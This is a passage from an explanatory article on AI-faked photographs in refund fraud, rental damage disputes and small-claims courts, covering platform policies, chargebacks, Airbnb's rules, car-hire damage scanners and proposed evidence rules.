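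Hobart admitted that his story would be "pretty easy" to fake. ARY News' *DoorDash confirms driver used AI image to fake delivery* (2026) reports that another customer in Austin described the same trick by a driver with the same display name. DoorDash could also check Hobart's story against its own records, which should show whether the driver's phone went near his house. If the driver's picture had been more convincing, a restaurant or app might have used it in good faith to refuse an honest customer a refund.

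### What platforms and police have done

Chinese media reported in April 2025 that Pinduoduo, Taobao, Douyin and other large platforms would stop forcing merchants to give refunds without a return once a buyer had received the goods, and would leave those requests to merchants. Platforms and regulators were tightening their policies that summer, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Images Used for E-Commerce Refund Fraud in China*. Merchants in the 2026 interview study still complained that platforms refunded buyers without consulting them. Some may have been describing older cases, but a policy change doesn't help much if support staff and software still approve claims by default.

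The companies have said less about the image checks they have introduced. Zomato's chief executive, Aditya Mangla, told Business Standard in December 2025 that the company had rolled out safeguards and "early-detection models", but he gave no error rates. Chinese authorities have also launched AI tools to detect fake refund pictures, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Images Used in E-Commerce Refund Fraud in China* (2026), an AI-written summary that doesn't identify the tools. Merchants can't tell whether any of these systems is better than checking pictures by eye without knowing how often it misses fakes and flags real pictures.

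An expert surnamed Zhao told China Daily that platforms don't have to verify buyers' evidence thoroughly, because they know little about the transaction. Zhao thought platforms should still warn merchants when a picture shows clear signs of AI. A warning would leave the decision to the merchant, who knows the goods, though the merchant would need time to act on it.

Other controls check the customer's account instead of the picture. Some Chinese platforms approve the first few refunds for a normal account and have a person review accounts with unusually frequent refunds. Swiggy, Zomato's rival in India, has promoted a system that looks for patterns of abuse across devices, so opening a new account on the same phone may not hide earlier abuse.

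A man in China used 75 mobile phones to place more than 100 orders for expensive fruit such as durians and cherries, claimed refunds with AI-made pictures of rot, and sold the undamaged fruit, according to *Chinese Man Sentenced for Using AI-Generated Rotten Fruit Images for E-Commerce Fraud*. He seems to have exploited the trust that platforms place in accounts with few refunds, since he averaged fewer than two orders per phone and most of the phones would have had almost no refund history. The police found him through internet addresses and other data, and a court sentenced him. As in Australia's insurance cases, the pattern across many claims mattered more than any single picture.

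Wrongly banning a delivery worker does much more harm than wrongly banning a customer, because the worker loses an income, while the customer can often get back on the app by registering with another phone number. Zomato dismisses about 5,000 delivery workers a month for fraud of all kinds, most of which has nothing to do with AI. The harm from a mistaken dismissal is a good reason for its policy of acting only on repeated complaints.

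### When the buyer asks the bank instead

If a shop refuses a refund, the buyer may still get the money back through a chargeback, in which the bank that issued her card reverses the payment. She tells her bank what went wrong, usually within about 120 days. The bank sends the dispute through the card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the merchant's bank, which takes the money back from the merchant. The merchant then has a few weeks to accept the loss or send evidence. If the two banks still disagree, the network can rule on the case and charge the loser a fee, which may be far more than the price of an inexpensive item.

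The shop's refusal doesn't bind the buyer's bank. The bank hasn't seen the lamp either. It decides from documents, which the card network's rules group by type of complaint.

| What the buyer tells the bank | What the merchant can usually send |
|---|---|
| The goods never arrived | Tracking to the buyer's address, a signature or a delivery photograph |
| The goods arrived damaged or weren't as described | The listing, proof of their condition at dispatch, the messages, and proof that the buyer didn't offer to return them |
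| She didn't make the payment | Records that link her to the order, such as her device, address and earlier purchases |

For damaged goods, both networks normally expect the buyer to have tried to settle the matter with the merchant and to have returned the goods or offered to. A merchant who doubts a photograph should therefore offer a prepaid return label in writing rather than simply refuse. If the buyer ignores the offer, the merchant has a record that a bank can easily understand. A detector's score is much weaker evidence, because the bank can't judge the detector and the merchant may have tried several. A merchant who told the buyer to throw the goods away can't complain later that they weren't returned.

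This procedure doesn't suit food well, because customers can't return a meal. The bank has only the customer's photograph and whatever records the app and the restaurant hold. A courier could also fabricate a doorstep photograph that appears to prove the food arrived.

A false claim of damage is also hard to beat with the evidence that works best against other false disputes. Since 2023, when a buyer denies making a payment, Visa's rules have let the merchant use two older payments that she didn't dispute, with matching details such as the same device or internet address, to shift the loss back to her bank. Those payments don't help when the buyer agrees that she bought an item but says it arrived broken.

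Merchants leave many chargebacks uncontested. Suppose that contesting one takes £10 of staff time and that the merchant wins 40% of the disputes it contests. Contesting a £40 chargeback then recovers £16 on average, which more than covers the staff time, but contesting a £15 one recovers only £6. Merchants usually also pay a fee for each chargeback, and card networks can penalise those with too many. A shop may therefore refund a buyer whose picture it believes is fake because a chargeback would cost more, and a dishonest buyer who knows this can threaten one.

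On a marketplace or delivery app, the buyer has usually paid the platform, so a chargeback goes to the platform first. The platform may take the money from the merchant or close the buyer's account, which deters someone who orders from it every week. Chinese buyers mostly pay by bank debit or mobile wallet rather than credit card, as Zhang and colleagues explain, so they have to settle disputes with the platform. The platform's decision is harder to reopen in China, for both honest and dishonest buyers.

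British buyers who pay by credit card have a further right under section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974, which makes the card company jointly liable for a breach of contract if the item cost more than £100 and no more than £30,000. Because this right comes from statute and not from the card networks' rules, the buyer has to show that the merchant broke the contract, and a photograph of a cracked screen may be the main evidence. Buying through a marketplace can remove the protection, because the law generally requires a direct link between the card company and the seller.

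## Damage charges in holiday lets, car hire and rented homes

In a dispute over a rented flat or car, the owner often has both the photographs and the customer's card details or deposit, whereas in a refund dispute the buyer usually has the photograph and the merchant stands to lose the money. After the customer returns the keys, the host, hire firm or landlord can photograph the damage, choose which pictures to send and sometimes take the payment without asking again.

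A customer accused of damage has to show that they didn't cause it, when they can no longer enter the property. Rick Hough told Which? for *How your holiday rental could charge you £500 for damages* that his group noticed a hole in a rug when they arrived at a holiday let in Monmouthshire, with an armchair apparently placed to cover it, but thought nothing of it. After they got home, the host kept their £125 deposit and asked for another £229, and Hough couldn't prove that the hole was already there. Of the Which? members who said that a holiday rental had falsely accused them of damage, 40% paid anyway. This figure relies on the members' own accounts, and some of the accusations may have been true.

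Owners could overcharge customers for damage long before image generators existed. In about 2009, Arizona's attorney general obtained a $139,000 consent judgment against a car-hire outlet at Phoenix airport. The office said the outlet had falsified repair notices and wrongly billed at least 80 customers for windscreen damage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *More for Your Money* (2011). In some cases it had charged two people for the same chip, so one genuine photograph would have supported both bills.

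### The Manhattan case

The best-known dispute over altered pictures in a holiday let began in 2025, when a London-based academic booked a one-bedroom flat in Manhattan for two and a half months. She left after seven weeks because she felt unsafe in the area. Soon afterwards, the host told Airbnb that she had caused more than £12,000 (about $16,000) of damage. His allegations included a urine-stained mattress and damage to a sofa, a television, a microwave and an air conditioner, and he sent pictures of a coffee table that appeared to be cracked (*Airbnb guest says images were altered in false £12,000 damage claim*, The Guardian, 2025).

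The guest denied all of it and said the host was retaliating because she had left early. She saw that the cracks in two pictures of the table didn't match, and believed someone had edited the pictures or generated them with AI. Airbnb nevertheless told her, "after careful review of the photos", to reimburse the host £5,314, less than half of what he had claimed. She appealed, pointed out the mismatch and offered testimony from someone who had been with her at check-out.

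The Guardian then questioned Airbnb about the case. Five days later, Airbnb accepted her appeal and credited her account with £500. When she said she wouldn't book with the company again, it offered her £854, a fifth of the cost of her stay. She refused, and Airbnb refunded the full £4,269 price of her booking, as compensation and not as the return of a damage payment. It also took down the host's negative review of her, apologised and announced an internal review of how it had handled the case.

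Airbnb told the host it couldn't verify his images, warned him for breaking its terms and said it would remove him after another similar report. He didn't respond to The Guardian. Airbnb's response shows that it no longer relied on the pictures, but not that anyone used AI to make them. A crack can look different from another angle or lengthen between two photographs, although the guest said genuine pictures couldn't differ as these did. PetaPixel's *Airbnb Host Allegedly Edited Images to Make False Damages Claim Against Guest* (2025) uses the word "allegedly", whereas Which? states as fact that the host used AI.

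Airbnb didn't need to settle that question to decide the claim. The host was asking for money, and two pictures that showed the damage differently were poor proof of it. A reviewer could have asked him for a continuous video of the table and paid nothing for the table if he didn't send one.

### How Airbnb handles a damage claim now

An Airbnb host who finds damage has to document it and file a request for payment within 14 days of the guest's check-out. The guest then has 24 hours to respond, according to Airbnb. If the guest refuses, pays only part of the sum or doesn't answer, the host can ask Airbnb for the money within 30 days of check-out. Airbnb's guarantee to hosts covers up to $3m per stay. If Airbnb pays the host, it can try to recover the money from the guest.

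Airbnb's *Host Damage Protection Terms* (2026) require the host to explain when and how the damage happened, prove ownership, and list each item with its age, condition and repair cost. For most belongings, Airbnb pays no more than the item's value after depreciation. Airbnb can also inspect the property.

Airbnb added a rule about fabricated evidence in February 2026, and it took effect for existing users on 20 April. Hosts must send accurate evidence that nobody has faked or altered to mislead, with AI or by other means. If Airbnb can't verify what a host sends, it can ask for documents from an independent third party, ask the host to record the damage another way, or refuse the request. A host who commits fraud loses the guarantee and every pending request, and Airbnb will pass the details to fraud prevention agencies and the police.

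Airbnb's *About the updates to our Terms* (2026) describes the rule more broadly, as excluding AI-generated content. The difference matters to a host who uses AI to translate a plumber's quotation, because the translation is AI-generated but doesn't falsify anything. Sending the original quotation with the translation would avoid the problem. *Airbnb's April 20 Terms Update*, from the trade site Rental Scale-Up, presents the rule as a response to the Manhattan case, but Airbnb doesn't give that reason in its list of changes.

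Airbnb's power to demand different evidence is probably more useful than its ban on fabricated pictures. The ban doesn't make them easier to recognise, and Airbnb had already accepted the Manhattan pictures after a review. In October 2026 it rejected the A$1,700 request over an overflowing toilet, but it isn't clear whether this was because of the new rule or the guest's objections.

Airbnb's *Brugsvilkår* (2026), the terms of service on its Danish site, set different rules for damage charges depending on where the guest lives. If she lives in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK, Airbnb can charge her card no more than $500 for damage, although it can pursue the rest through debt collectors or the courts. The burden of proof in such a dispute "always lies with Airbnb". For guests in most other countries, Airbnb decides "in its sole discretion" whether the guest is responsible,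 and the equivalent clause sets no limit on the charge.

Some letting companies avoid small disputes by covering accidental damage, so nobody has to prove who broke a lamp. Which? found that Rural Retreats covers up to £150 in most of its one- and two-bedroom cottages, and that Classic Cottages covers up to £350 for an extra £18. Guests pay for this cover through higher prices, but they also pay when they lose a deposit over damage they didn't cause.

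### Car-hire scanners

Some hire firms now inspect cars with drive-through scanners. Cameras take thousands of pictures in seconds, and software compares them with an earlier record to find new marks. Stewart (2026), in *AI Rental Car Scans Produce Questionable Reports, Real Bills*, reports that Hertz uses scanners from the Israeli company UVeye and Sixt uses a system called ProovStation.

A single photograph of a scratched door can't show which customer scratched it. Scans taken as the car leaves and returns can show that a scratch appeared between them. The scanner also records the car from the same positions each time, so differences between scans are easier to interpret than differences between phone photographs. But if the first scan is too early or the second too late, someone moving the car around the firm's own car park could have caused the scratch.

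A before-and-after comparison is unreliable if a person inspects the car at pick-up and a scanner inspects it on return. Suppose a car has five small marks and the clerk notes one. The scanner finds all five, so four look new although the customer caused none of them. UVeye reportedly advertises that its scanners detect five times as much damage as manual checks, which suggests that this could happen often. Hertz describes its system as comparing scans from before and after the rental. According to Sixt's *Car Gate*, the company makes the comparison only if earlier photographs are available and the pick-up branch had a scanner, so there may be no comparison when a customer returns the car to a different branch.

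A rental firm can still bill a customer wrongly when it has two scans of the car. The Drive's *It's Not Just Hertz* reports that Sixt charged two renters for damage it later admitted was already there. According to Supercar Blondie's *More rental car companies are joining Hertz in adopting AI damage scanners*, the mistake came from a mix-up over the dates of the photographs, and Sixt dropped the charges. The renters could get the charges dropped because Sixt held dated pictures that supported their case.

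Hertz's customers have mostly complained about trivial marks, high fees and the difficulty of reaching a person. In a letter to the company, the US senator Blumenthal (2025) wrote that Hertz had charged a renter $195 ($80 for the repair and $115 in fees) for a dent that neither the renter nor a Hertz employee had seen. According to Frommer's, another renter was billed $440 for a scuffed wheel ($250 for the repair, $125 for processing and $65 for administration). None of these complaints alleges that Hertz fabricated a picture.

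Hertz offered to cut the $195 to $130 if the renter paid within a day. A renter who thought he had an even chance of winning a dispute would expect to pay $97.50 on average if he contested the bill, a saving of only $32.50. He would also have to deal with a chatbot that could only flag the case for a person to review later. Many people will pay under those terms even if they did nothing wrong. In the $440 case, the renter emailed Hertz and learned that he could expect an answer within ten business days, but the discount expired after seven days.

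Hertz had scanned more than 675,000 vehicles by August 2025 and found no billable damage on over 97% of them, according to Mexico Business News' *Hertz Uses AI for Car Checks Amid Scrutiny and Disputes*. That figure doesn't measure how many of the bills were correct. If, for example, 2% of cars returned with new damage, and the scanner flagged 90% of those cars but also 1% of the others, it would flag 18 of every 1,000 cars correctly and about 10 wrongly. About 2.8% of customers would get a bill, which fits Hertz's figure, but more than a third of those bills would be mistaken.

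Hertz was apparently the only American hire company that billed customers without a person checking the scanner's finding first, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Mace Investigates Use of Artificial Intelligence for Car Rental Damage Assessments* (2025). Sixt starts a claim only after trained staff confirm that the damage is new. This check is useful, but staff can still approve a false comparison, as happened with the wrongly billed Sixt renters. Reviewers would make fewer mistakes if they had to open the pick-up pictures and check the dates before approving a bill.

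Romjue (2026), in *AI Can Supply The Damage Data, But Operators Must Apply The Judgments*, described a panel at a Texas trade show in May 2026 as the car hire industry's first open discussion of the scanners. The magazine advised firms to tell renters that they will record the car at the start and end of the rental.

### Deposits on rented homes

Tenants in Britain are in a stronger position than holidaymakers because landlords can't simply keep the deposit. In England and Wales, a landlord who takes a deposit on an ordinary private tenancy must protect it in a government-approved scheme within 30 days, but this rule doesn't cover holiday lets. The schemes offer free adjudication if the two sides disagree at the end of the tenancy. Both sides normally have to agree to use it, and otherwise the dispute can go to court.

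The adjudicator decides from documents, without visiting the home or holding a hearing. The deposit remains the tenant's money unless the landlord shows, on the balance of probabilities, that they are entitled to some of it. If a landlord claims £350 for a scorched worktop and sends only a photograph from the end of the tenancy, the adjudicator will probably award nothing. The photograph may be genuine, but without a record of the worktop's condition at the start, it can't show that the tenant scorched it.

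Adjudicators compare the check-in inventory with the check-out report, and treat photographs mainly as support for the written descriptions. An undated close-up of a stain is hard to use if the adjudicator can't tell which room it shows or how big the stain is. A photograph also can't show a smell or whether an oven works. The inventory carries more weight if the tenant signed it or had a fair chance to correct it, and a report by an independent inventory clerk usually carries more weight than one written by either side.

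Even when the tenant caused the damage, the landlord can't charge for ordinary wear or end up with something better than before. If a tenant burns a £600 carpet that was seven years old and should have lasted ten, a fair award is about £180, for the three years of use the landlord lost. Max Rüther had no such rule to rely on when a bed broke at a Sykes holiday cottage in Wales. Sykes kept his £400 bond and asked for another £38, although the delivery note showed that a bed with a tweed frame and headboard had replaced a simple wooden one. Sykes refunded the bond after Which? got in touch.

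These rules make fabrication less rewarding but don't prevent it. A landlord with a genuine check-in inventory could still add a burn to a check-out photograph, and a tenant could send a fake picture of a spotless kitchen. An adjudicator who can't tell which picture is genuine can look at the clerk's report, a contractor's invoice or messages from the week the tenant left. If the evidence is still evenly balanced, the landlord's claim fails.

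### Recording the condition of a rental

A renter can make a useful record with a phone in about ten minutes for a car, or rather longer for a home.

1. Ask for the owner's own record, such as the inventory or the pick-up photographs, and compare it with what is there.
2. Film one continuous walk through the home or around the car, starting with the front door or the number plate. Then photograph each room or panel from a distance, and each defect close up with a coin beside it. For a car, include the windscreen, the tyres and the mileage.
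3. Send the defects to the owner in writing the same day, with the pictures, through the platform's messages or by email.
4. Report anything that breaks during the rental when it happens.
5. Repeat the same views in the same order just before leaving. If the desk is closed, film the parked car and the key going into the box.
6. Keep the original files until the deposit is back and the time for any claim has passed.

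The third step is the easiest to skip. According to The Points Guy, a couple who hired a BMW from Sixt noticed a deep scrape and heavy scuffs on a tyre rim. They photographed and filmed the car, but they were in a hurry and didn't go back to the counter to report the damage, which they regretted for months.

Sending the record early matters because renters can fabricate photographs too. If a picture first appears after the bill, the renter could have edited it, knowing which mark to remove. A film sent at check-out is more persuasive because the renter made it before knowing what the owner would complain about. The email or platform message also gives it a date that the renter can't change, which is more reliable than a date printed on the picture by a timestamp app. A signed provenance record would help in the same way, but few renters' phones make one.

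A slow, unbroken film also covers items that the renter had no particular reason to photograph, whereas ten close-ups of undamaged furniture prove little about an eleventh item. A tidy set of matching views lets a reviewer make the comparison in a minute, without any knowledge of image forensics. Comparison apps are less reliable. When The Drive tried an app from Ravin on a dirty car, it missed two obvious paint chips but flagged a reflection as minor damage. Stewart mistakenly describes this as a test of the hire firms' scanners.

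If a bill arrives, the renter should reply before any deadline, even if only to deny the damage and attach the film, because an Airbnb host can take the claim further if the renter doesn't respond within 24 hours. The renter should also ask for the owner's photographs from before and after the rental, with their dates, and for the item's age and a repair invoice. Paying early to get a discount makes a Hertz charge much harder to appeal, according to AutoSlash (2025), a car-hire booking service. If the owner has already taken the money, the renter may be able to recover it through a chargeback or a section 75 claim, and the bank will also want to see what the renter sent on the day of departure.

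## Small-claims courts and tribunals

A dispute over a dented bumper, a scratched hire car or a lost deposit usually reaches a court only after the insurer, platform or deposit scheme has failed to settle it. The judge sees much the same photographs as the first decision-maker, and generally has less time and money to examine them.

### How a photograph reaches the judge

Suppose the insurer refuses to pay the driver with the dented bumper, and she sues it for £650 in England, where the small-claims procedure covers most disputes worth up to £10,000. After she files a form and pays a fee, the court normally sends both sides to a free telephone mediation of up to an hour. The mediator helps them bargain but doesn't rule on the evidence, so a fabricated photograph can lead to a settlement without anyone having judged whether it is genuine. *Navigating Deepfakes in Litigation, Arbitration and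 Mediation*, a guide from the law firm Crowell, notes that rules of evidence tend to be laxer in mediation and arbitration than in court.

If they don't settle, each side sends the other its documents, usually at least two weeks before the hearing. The driver will probably send her three pictures as prints or in a PDF, so the judge won't have the original files. The hearing may last an hour or two. The strict rules of evidence don't apply, and the judge can choose any fair procedure, skip the oath and limit cross-examination.

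Few people bring a lawyer to small-claims court, partly because the winner usually can't recover the cost of one. California generally bars lawyers from small-claims hearings. In England, an insurer may send a solicitor to face a driver who has never been in a courtroom.

Experts also cost too much. In England, a party needs the judge's permission to use an expert and can recover no more than £750 of the fee. If each side paid £480, as the couple with the stained carpet did, the two reports would cost £960 in a dispute over £650. *The End of Reality?* (2025), from NAPCO, an American association of presiding judges and court executives, quotes a speaker who says that courts may need experts because people can no longer trust their senses, "and that changes the cost".

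Relaxed evidence rules help people without legal training, but they also make photographs more useful to a cheat. New Zealand's Tenancy Tribunal, which settles landlord-tenant disputes, can consider evidence that a court would exclude. In a case it finished hearing in June 2026, the tribunal explained that when the two sides contradict each other, an applicant can prove a claim only with objective evidence, such as photographs or an independent witness. A landlord without an independent witness can now fake a photograph in seconds. The tribunal isn't an investigative body and can't order anyone to disclose evidence, according to an RNZ (2025) article about another tenancy case.

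### What Rule 901 asks

A person who offers a photograph in an American federal court first has to authenticate it, which means showing that it is what they say it is. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the judge decides only whether there is enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the photograph is genuine. The driver could meet this standard by testifying that she took the picture herself and that it shows her bumper as it looked that evening. The jury would then decide whether to believe her.

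A confident liar can pass this test too. In an ordinary lawsuit, the better protection is that the insurer's lawyers can demand the original file months before the trial, question the driver under oath and hire someone to examine her phone.

A small-claims judge decides both the law and the facts, usually without any of that preparation, and so tends to go straight to how believable the picture is. This isn't always a disadvantage. According to the Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Deepfakes in Courtrooms*, judges who sit without a jury have broad discretion to assess credibility from the surrounding context, and can give a picture no weight without having to exclude it first.

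### The fake witness in California

The best-known American ruling on fabricated AI evidence, *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, concerns video. Ariel and Maridol Mendones, who had no lawyer, sued a property management company in Alameda County, California, over a housing dispute. They asked for summary judgment, a ruling in their favour without a trial. Their exhibits included two videos in which a witness called Geri Haas appeared to speak in support of them.

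Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that the woman in the videos had almost no facial expression and that the footage looped. Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts* reports that the speech was monotone and lacked normal pauses, and that the mouth didn't match the words. The judge could also compare the videos with another exhibit, which appeared to show the real Haas in conversation. At a hearing on 12 June 2025, Maridol Mendones said that some witnesses in the suspect exhibits had died or that she couldn't contact them, which reinforced the judge's suspicion, according to an extract of the ruling published by EDRM, an organisation for specialists in electronic evidence.

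In July the judge ordered the couple to answer questions about the exhibits and explain why she shouldn't end their case. Mendones tried to shift the blame for one video to Haas. eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025) quotes the judge's answer, which relied on the file's metadata. The metadata listed an iPhone 6 Plus running iOS 12.5.5, but Apple's AI features require iOS 18 and at least an iPhone 15 Pro. The judge said she was assuming the metadata was true. It couldn't establish on its own where the video came from, but it did show that the couple's evidence was inconsistent with their explanation.

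On 9 September 2025 Kolakowski dismissed the whole lawsuit. She considered a fine too light and a referral for prosecution too severe, according to PilieroMazza's *Artificial Intelligence or Artificial Interference*. In November she refused to reconsider.

The case is a poor guide to how a small-claims court would handle a doctored photograph. Frank on Fraud's blog post *Deepfake Fraud Testimony Caught In Court By Judge* puts the claim at $8.7m. The judge had a genuine video for comparison, held a hearing about her suspicions and gave the couple weeks to answer written questions. The fake was also crude. Futurism's *Burden of Spoof* describes a fuzzy face that barely moved except for the lips, and a jarring cut after which the movements repeated. A still photograph of a dented bumper would not have these flaws in movement.

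### Whom the new rules would reach

Lawmakers and judges have proposed several rules for AI evidence since 2025. Most of these proposals use a distinction supplied by Maura Grossman, a computer scientist and lawyer, and Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge. Their 2025 paper, *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI Generated Evidence*, separates evidence that everyone agrees came from an AI system from evidence that one side presents as an ordinary recording and the other suspects is AI-made, such as a doctored photograph of a bumper.

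Proposed Federal Rule 707 covers only evidence presented as AI output. Under the latest draft, a party who offered an AI system's conclusions without an expert witness would have to show that they were reliable, usually by calling an expert. The rule would not affect the bumper photograph, because the driver wouldn't present it as AI output. It could apply if the other side responded with a detector's finding that the photograph is AI-made, since that finding is itself an AI system's conclusion.

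Under draft Rule 901(c), a party who says that generative AI fabricated an exhibit must first present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The party who offered the exhibit must then show the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. Testimony from someone who knows the scene is enough under the current rule but ordinarily wouldn't meet this higher standard, because an honest witness may mistake a deepfake for the real thing.

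Neither rule is close to taking effect. Rule 707 was open for public comment from August 2025 to February 2026, and the comments were mixed. On 7 May, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the body of judges and lawyers that drafts these rules, decided not to take it further for now. The committee also saw no present need for Rule 901(c), because courts had seen few deepfakes. In a survey of federal judges, only fifteen reported dealing with the issue. The committee planned to perfect the wording and keep it ready.

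After that decision, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that Rule 707 was more than three years from taking effect in any form. The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether either rule is necessary. In November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

Even if both rules took effect, they wouldn't apply to the driver's case. Federal courts don't hear small claims, and state small-claims courts generally relax the rules of evidence, even in states that have copied the federal rules. Rule 901(c) would also change little when a judge sits without a jury, because the judge already asks whether the claim is more likely than not true.

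Louisiana's Act 250, which Mondaq's *AI Meets the Courtroom* calls the first statewide framework for AI-generated evidence, took effect on 1 August 2025. It requires attorneys to use reasonable diligence to verify evidence before offering it. An attorney who offers evidence without disclosing that it is false or artificially manipulated, and who knew or should have known this, faces contempt of court and professional discipline, according to the text quoted by the law firm Jones Walker. The duty doesn't apply to people who represent themselves, so in a dispute over a hire car it would bind the rental firm's lawyer but not a renter who appears without one.

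In 2025, the California legislature passed a bill that would have required the Judicial Council, which writes the state's court rules, to review how AI affects evidence and draft any rules that courts needed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Kolakowski dismissed the Mendones case under existing rules, and judges' existing powers over people who abuse the court also apply to people without a lawyer.

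In England and Wales, guidance from the senior judiciary warns judges and tribunal members that AI tools can produce fake text, images and video. The guidance applies to the judge who hears the driver's claim, but it offers no new way to test a photograph. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, has held a consultation on how lawyers use AI to prepare court documents, and the law firm Ashurst thinks it may lead to new rules. Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, argues that courts will probably need a specific framework for AI evidence, because such evidence leaves a much less concrete digital trace than metadata does. Under existing law, a self-represented claimant who signs a claim that she knows to be false already risks contempt proceedings.

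Ontario's proposal is the strictest of these. If a judge finds that a party has submitted AI-generated material without disclosing it, the court would presume the material inadmissible (Wilbur, 2026, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*). The proposed rules went to the province's attorney general, and the judge who led the work expected revised text in November. They are part of the general rules of civil procedure. Ontario's Small Claims Court has its own rules, but a judge there can borrow from the general ones to fill a gap. The presumption also applies only after someone has recognised that the material is AI-generated, which is the hard part. It would exclude the picture that the driver generated to illustrate a real dent, so she would have to rely on the garage's invoice.

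In October 2026 the Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees federally appointed judges, published guidance on digital evidence with checklists for judges (Mach, 2026, *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*). The guidance isn't binding, and most people who hear small claims in Canada aren't federal appointees, but they can still use it. The National Center for State Courts and the Thomson Reuters Institute offer American judges similar help in two short bench cards. Thomson Reuters lists fabricated receipts and manipulated photographs among the unacknowledged AI evidence that courts face, so the cards are more relevant to small claims than anything in the federal drafts.

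The one rule addressed directly to self-represented parties comes from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body that decides small claims. In *Can I use AI tools in evidence and arguments?*, the tribunal tells participants in plain language that they must not give fake evidence, including evidence that an AI tool created or altered. Giving the tribunal false information is an offence, and a participant who does so may have to pay for the other side's legal expenses and lost time. This probably deters some people who think of a touched-up photograph as harmless, but it doesn't help the tribunal detect one.

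### When someone calls a genuine photograph fake

As people learn that anyone can fake a recording, a person caught by a real one can more easily claim it is fake. Lawyers call this the liar's dividend. According to JD Supra's *Objection SustAIned*, litigants have begun to claim that an opponent's legitimate exhibit is AI-made.

*Huang v. Tesla* is the usual example of a party suggesting that recorded evidence might be fake. Walter Huang died in California in 2018 when his Tesla hit a motorway barrier with Autopilot on. His family sued and wanted to question Elon Musk under oath about recorded remarks on how safely the cars could drive themselves, including some from a 2016 conference interview. Tesla's lawyers replied that Musk couldn't remember the details and that, like many famous people, he was the subject of many deepfakes.

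In April 2023 Judge Evette Pennypacker called this argument "deeply troubling", because it would let any famous person avoid responsibility for what they had said in public. She provisionally ordered Musk to answer questions for up to three hours, and the case settled a year later. The family had lawyers, and an audience had watched the interview, so it was in a stronger position to resist the argument than a buyer who has one photograph of a cracked lamp and no lawyer or witnesses.

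Courts have mostly responded to such denials by asking for a reason. Draft Rule 901(c) is based on the principle that merely alleging a deepfake shouldn't oblige the other side to prove anything. The committee's note also cites a 2019 appeal ruling that upheld a decision to stop a defendant from showing the jury how easily a text message can be faked, because he hadn't connected the demonstration to the messages in his own case.

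Canadian judges have reached the same position without a new rule. In *R. v. Medow* (2025), an Ontario court accepted that deepfake technology is improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) lists what could support such a claim: unexplained edits, gaps in the file's history, a missing original, or a motive to fabricate it.

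A small-claims judge has good reason to ask for evidence that a photograph is fabricated, because people may dispute any picture that costs them money. Suppose 5 in every 100 photographs are fabricated, and people challenge 90% of the fabricated ones and 30% of the genuine ones. For every 100 photographs, the judge will hear roughly 33 challenges, of which only four or five will be right. If the judge accepted every challenge without evidence, about six in seven of the rejected photographs would be genuine.

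The requirement can be hard on an honest challenger. A tenant who knows that her landlord edited a burn into a photo of the worktop has no access to the landlord's phone, and in New Zealand the tribunal can't order the landlord to hand over the file. Her best evidence is her own video from the day she moved out, and without it she may have only her word.

### The few decisions on doctored pictures

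No published decision of a small-claims court or consumer tribunal from 2025 or 2026 appears to rest on a finding that a picture was made by AI. The closest case is from an ordinary county court in Dawu, in China's Hubei province. *原告在庭审中出示证据，右下角却显示AI生成？* (2026), from the Sichuan news outlet 川观新闻, describes the case based on the court's account.

A landlord, Li, sued a tenant, Xiong, for half a year's rent and unpaid utility bills. Li's daughter, Dong, who represented Li in court, had no proof of the utility debt. She therefore told the judge that Xiong was the home's first tenant and must have used all the water and electricity, and promised photographs of the meters from before and after the tenancy. The pictures she sent carried a watermark reading "Doubao AI generated". Doubao is a popular Chinese chatbot.

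The judge then asked about the meters. Dong first said that the home had its own, and later conceded that it shared one with the neighbouring flat. She finally admitted the fabrication and sent in real photographs. The court could have fined or detained her, but it only reprimanded her because she had confessed. It disregarded the fake pictures and said it would decide the claim on the real evidence. Kolakowski, by contrast, had ended the whole Mendones case, including any honest part of the claim.

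Dong carelessly left in the watermark, which she could have cropped out, but the questions would still have worked without it. A shared meter can't show what one tenant used, so her claim for the bills would have been weak even with genuine photographs.

In *13041927 Tribunal Order*, a 2026 New Zealand case, the Tenancy Tribunal considered whether a property manager had digitally altered her photos of a toilet, taken at the start of a tenancy. The adjudicator accepted her word that she had not, seeing no reason for a professional to doctor images over a few hundred dollars. The adjudicator also relied on a report from the company that runs the software she had used to take the photos.

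The report is the best of these three reasons because it came from outside the dispute, though the company's customers are property managers. The point about motive is weak, because people have faked pictures for much less than a few hundred dollars, and a professional who handles many tenancies could do it repeatedly. According to Canada's guidance, a system record can show that nobody changed a file after it was saved, but not that the scene was real when the camera recorded it.

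Other recent rulings deal with older kinds of alteration. In British Columbia, a man who had agreed to buy a house without seeing it put his own pictures next to the listing photographs to show the Civil Resolution Tribunal that someone had edited them, including to remove a large patch of peeling paint. Storeys reports that he still lost, because the law made him pay $1,225 for cancelling the purchase even if the seller had misrepresented the house. In Rotorua, New Zealand, a tenant denied having signed an inspection report, and the tribunal accepted the evidence of a handwriting expert, which few parties to a tenancy dispute can provide, according to Indian Weekender's *Rotorua tenant wins tribunal battle against landlords Stephen and Jasu Bhana*.

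Tribunals see a lot of AI use, mostly in written submissions. Nearly Legal's *AI issues in the First Tier Tribunal (Property Chamber) and Upper Tribunal* (2026) discusses problems with AI-written submissions in English property cases. New Zealand's Tenancy Tribunal issued its AI guidance after an influx of such submissions, according to The Lawyer Mag's *Influx of AI-generated submissions drives rollout of new use guidance*. A small-claims judge in Ontario told the litigator Kathryn Manning that AI-generated material was increasingly common, and was sometimes better written than before but of doubtful accuracy.

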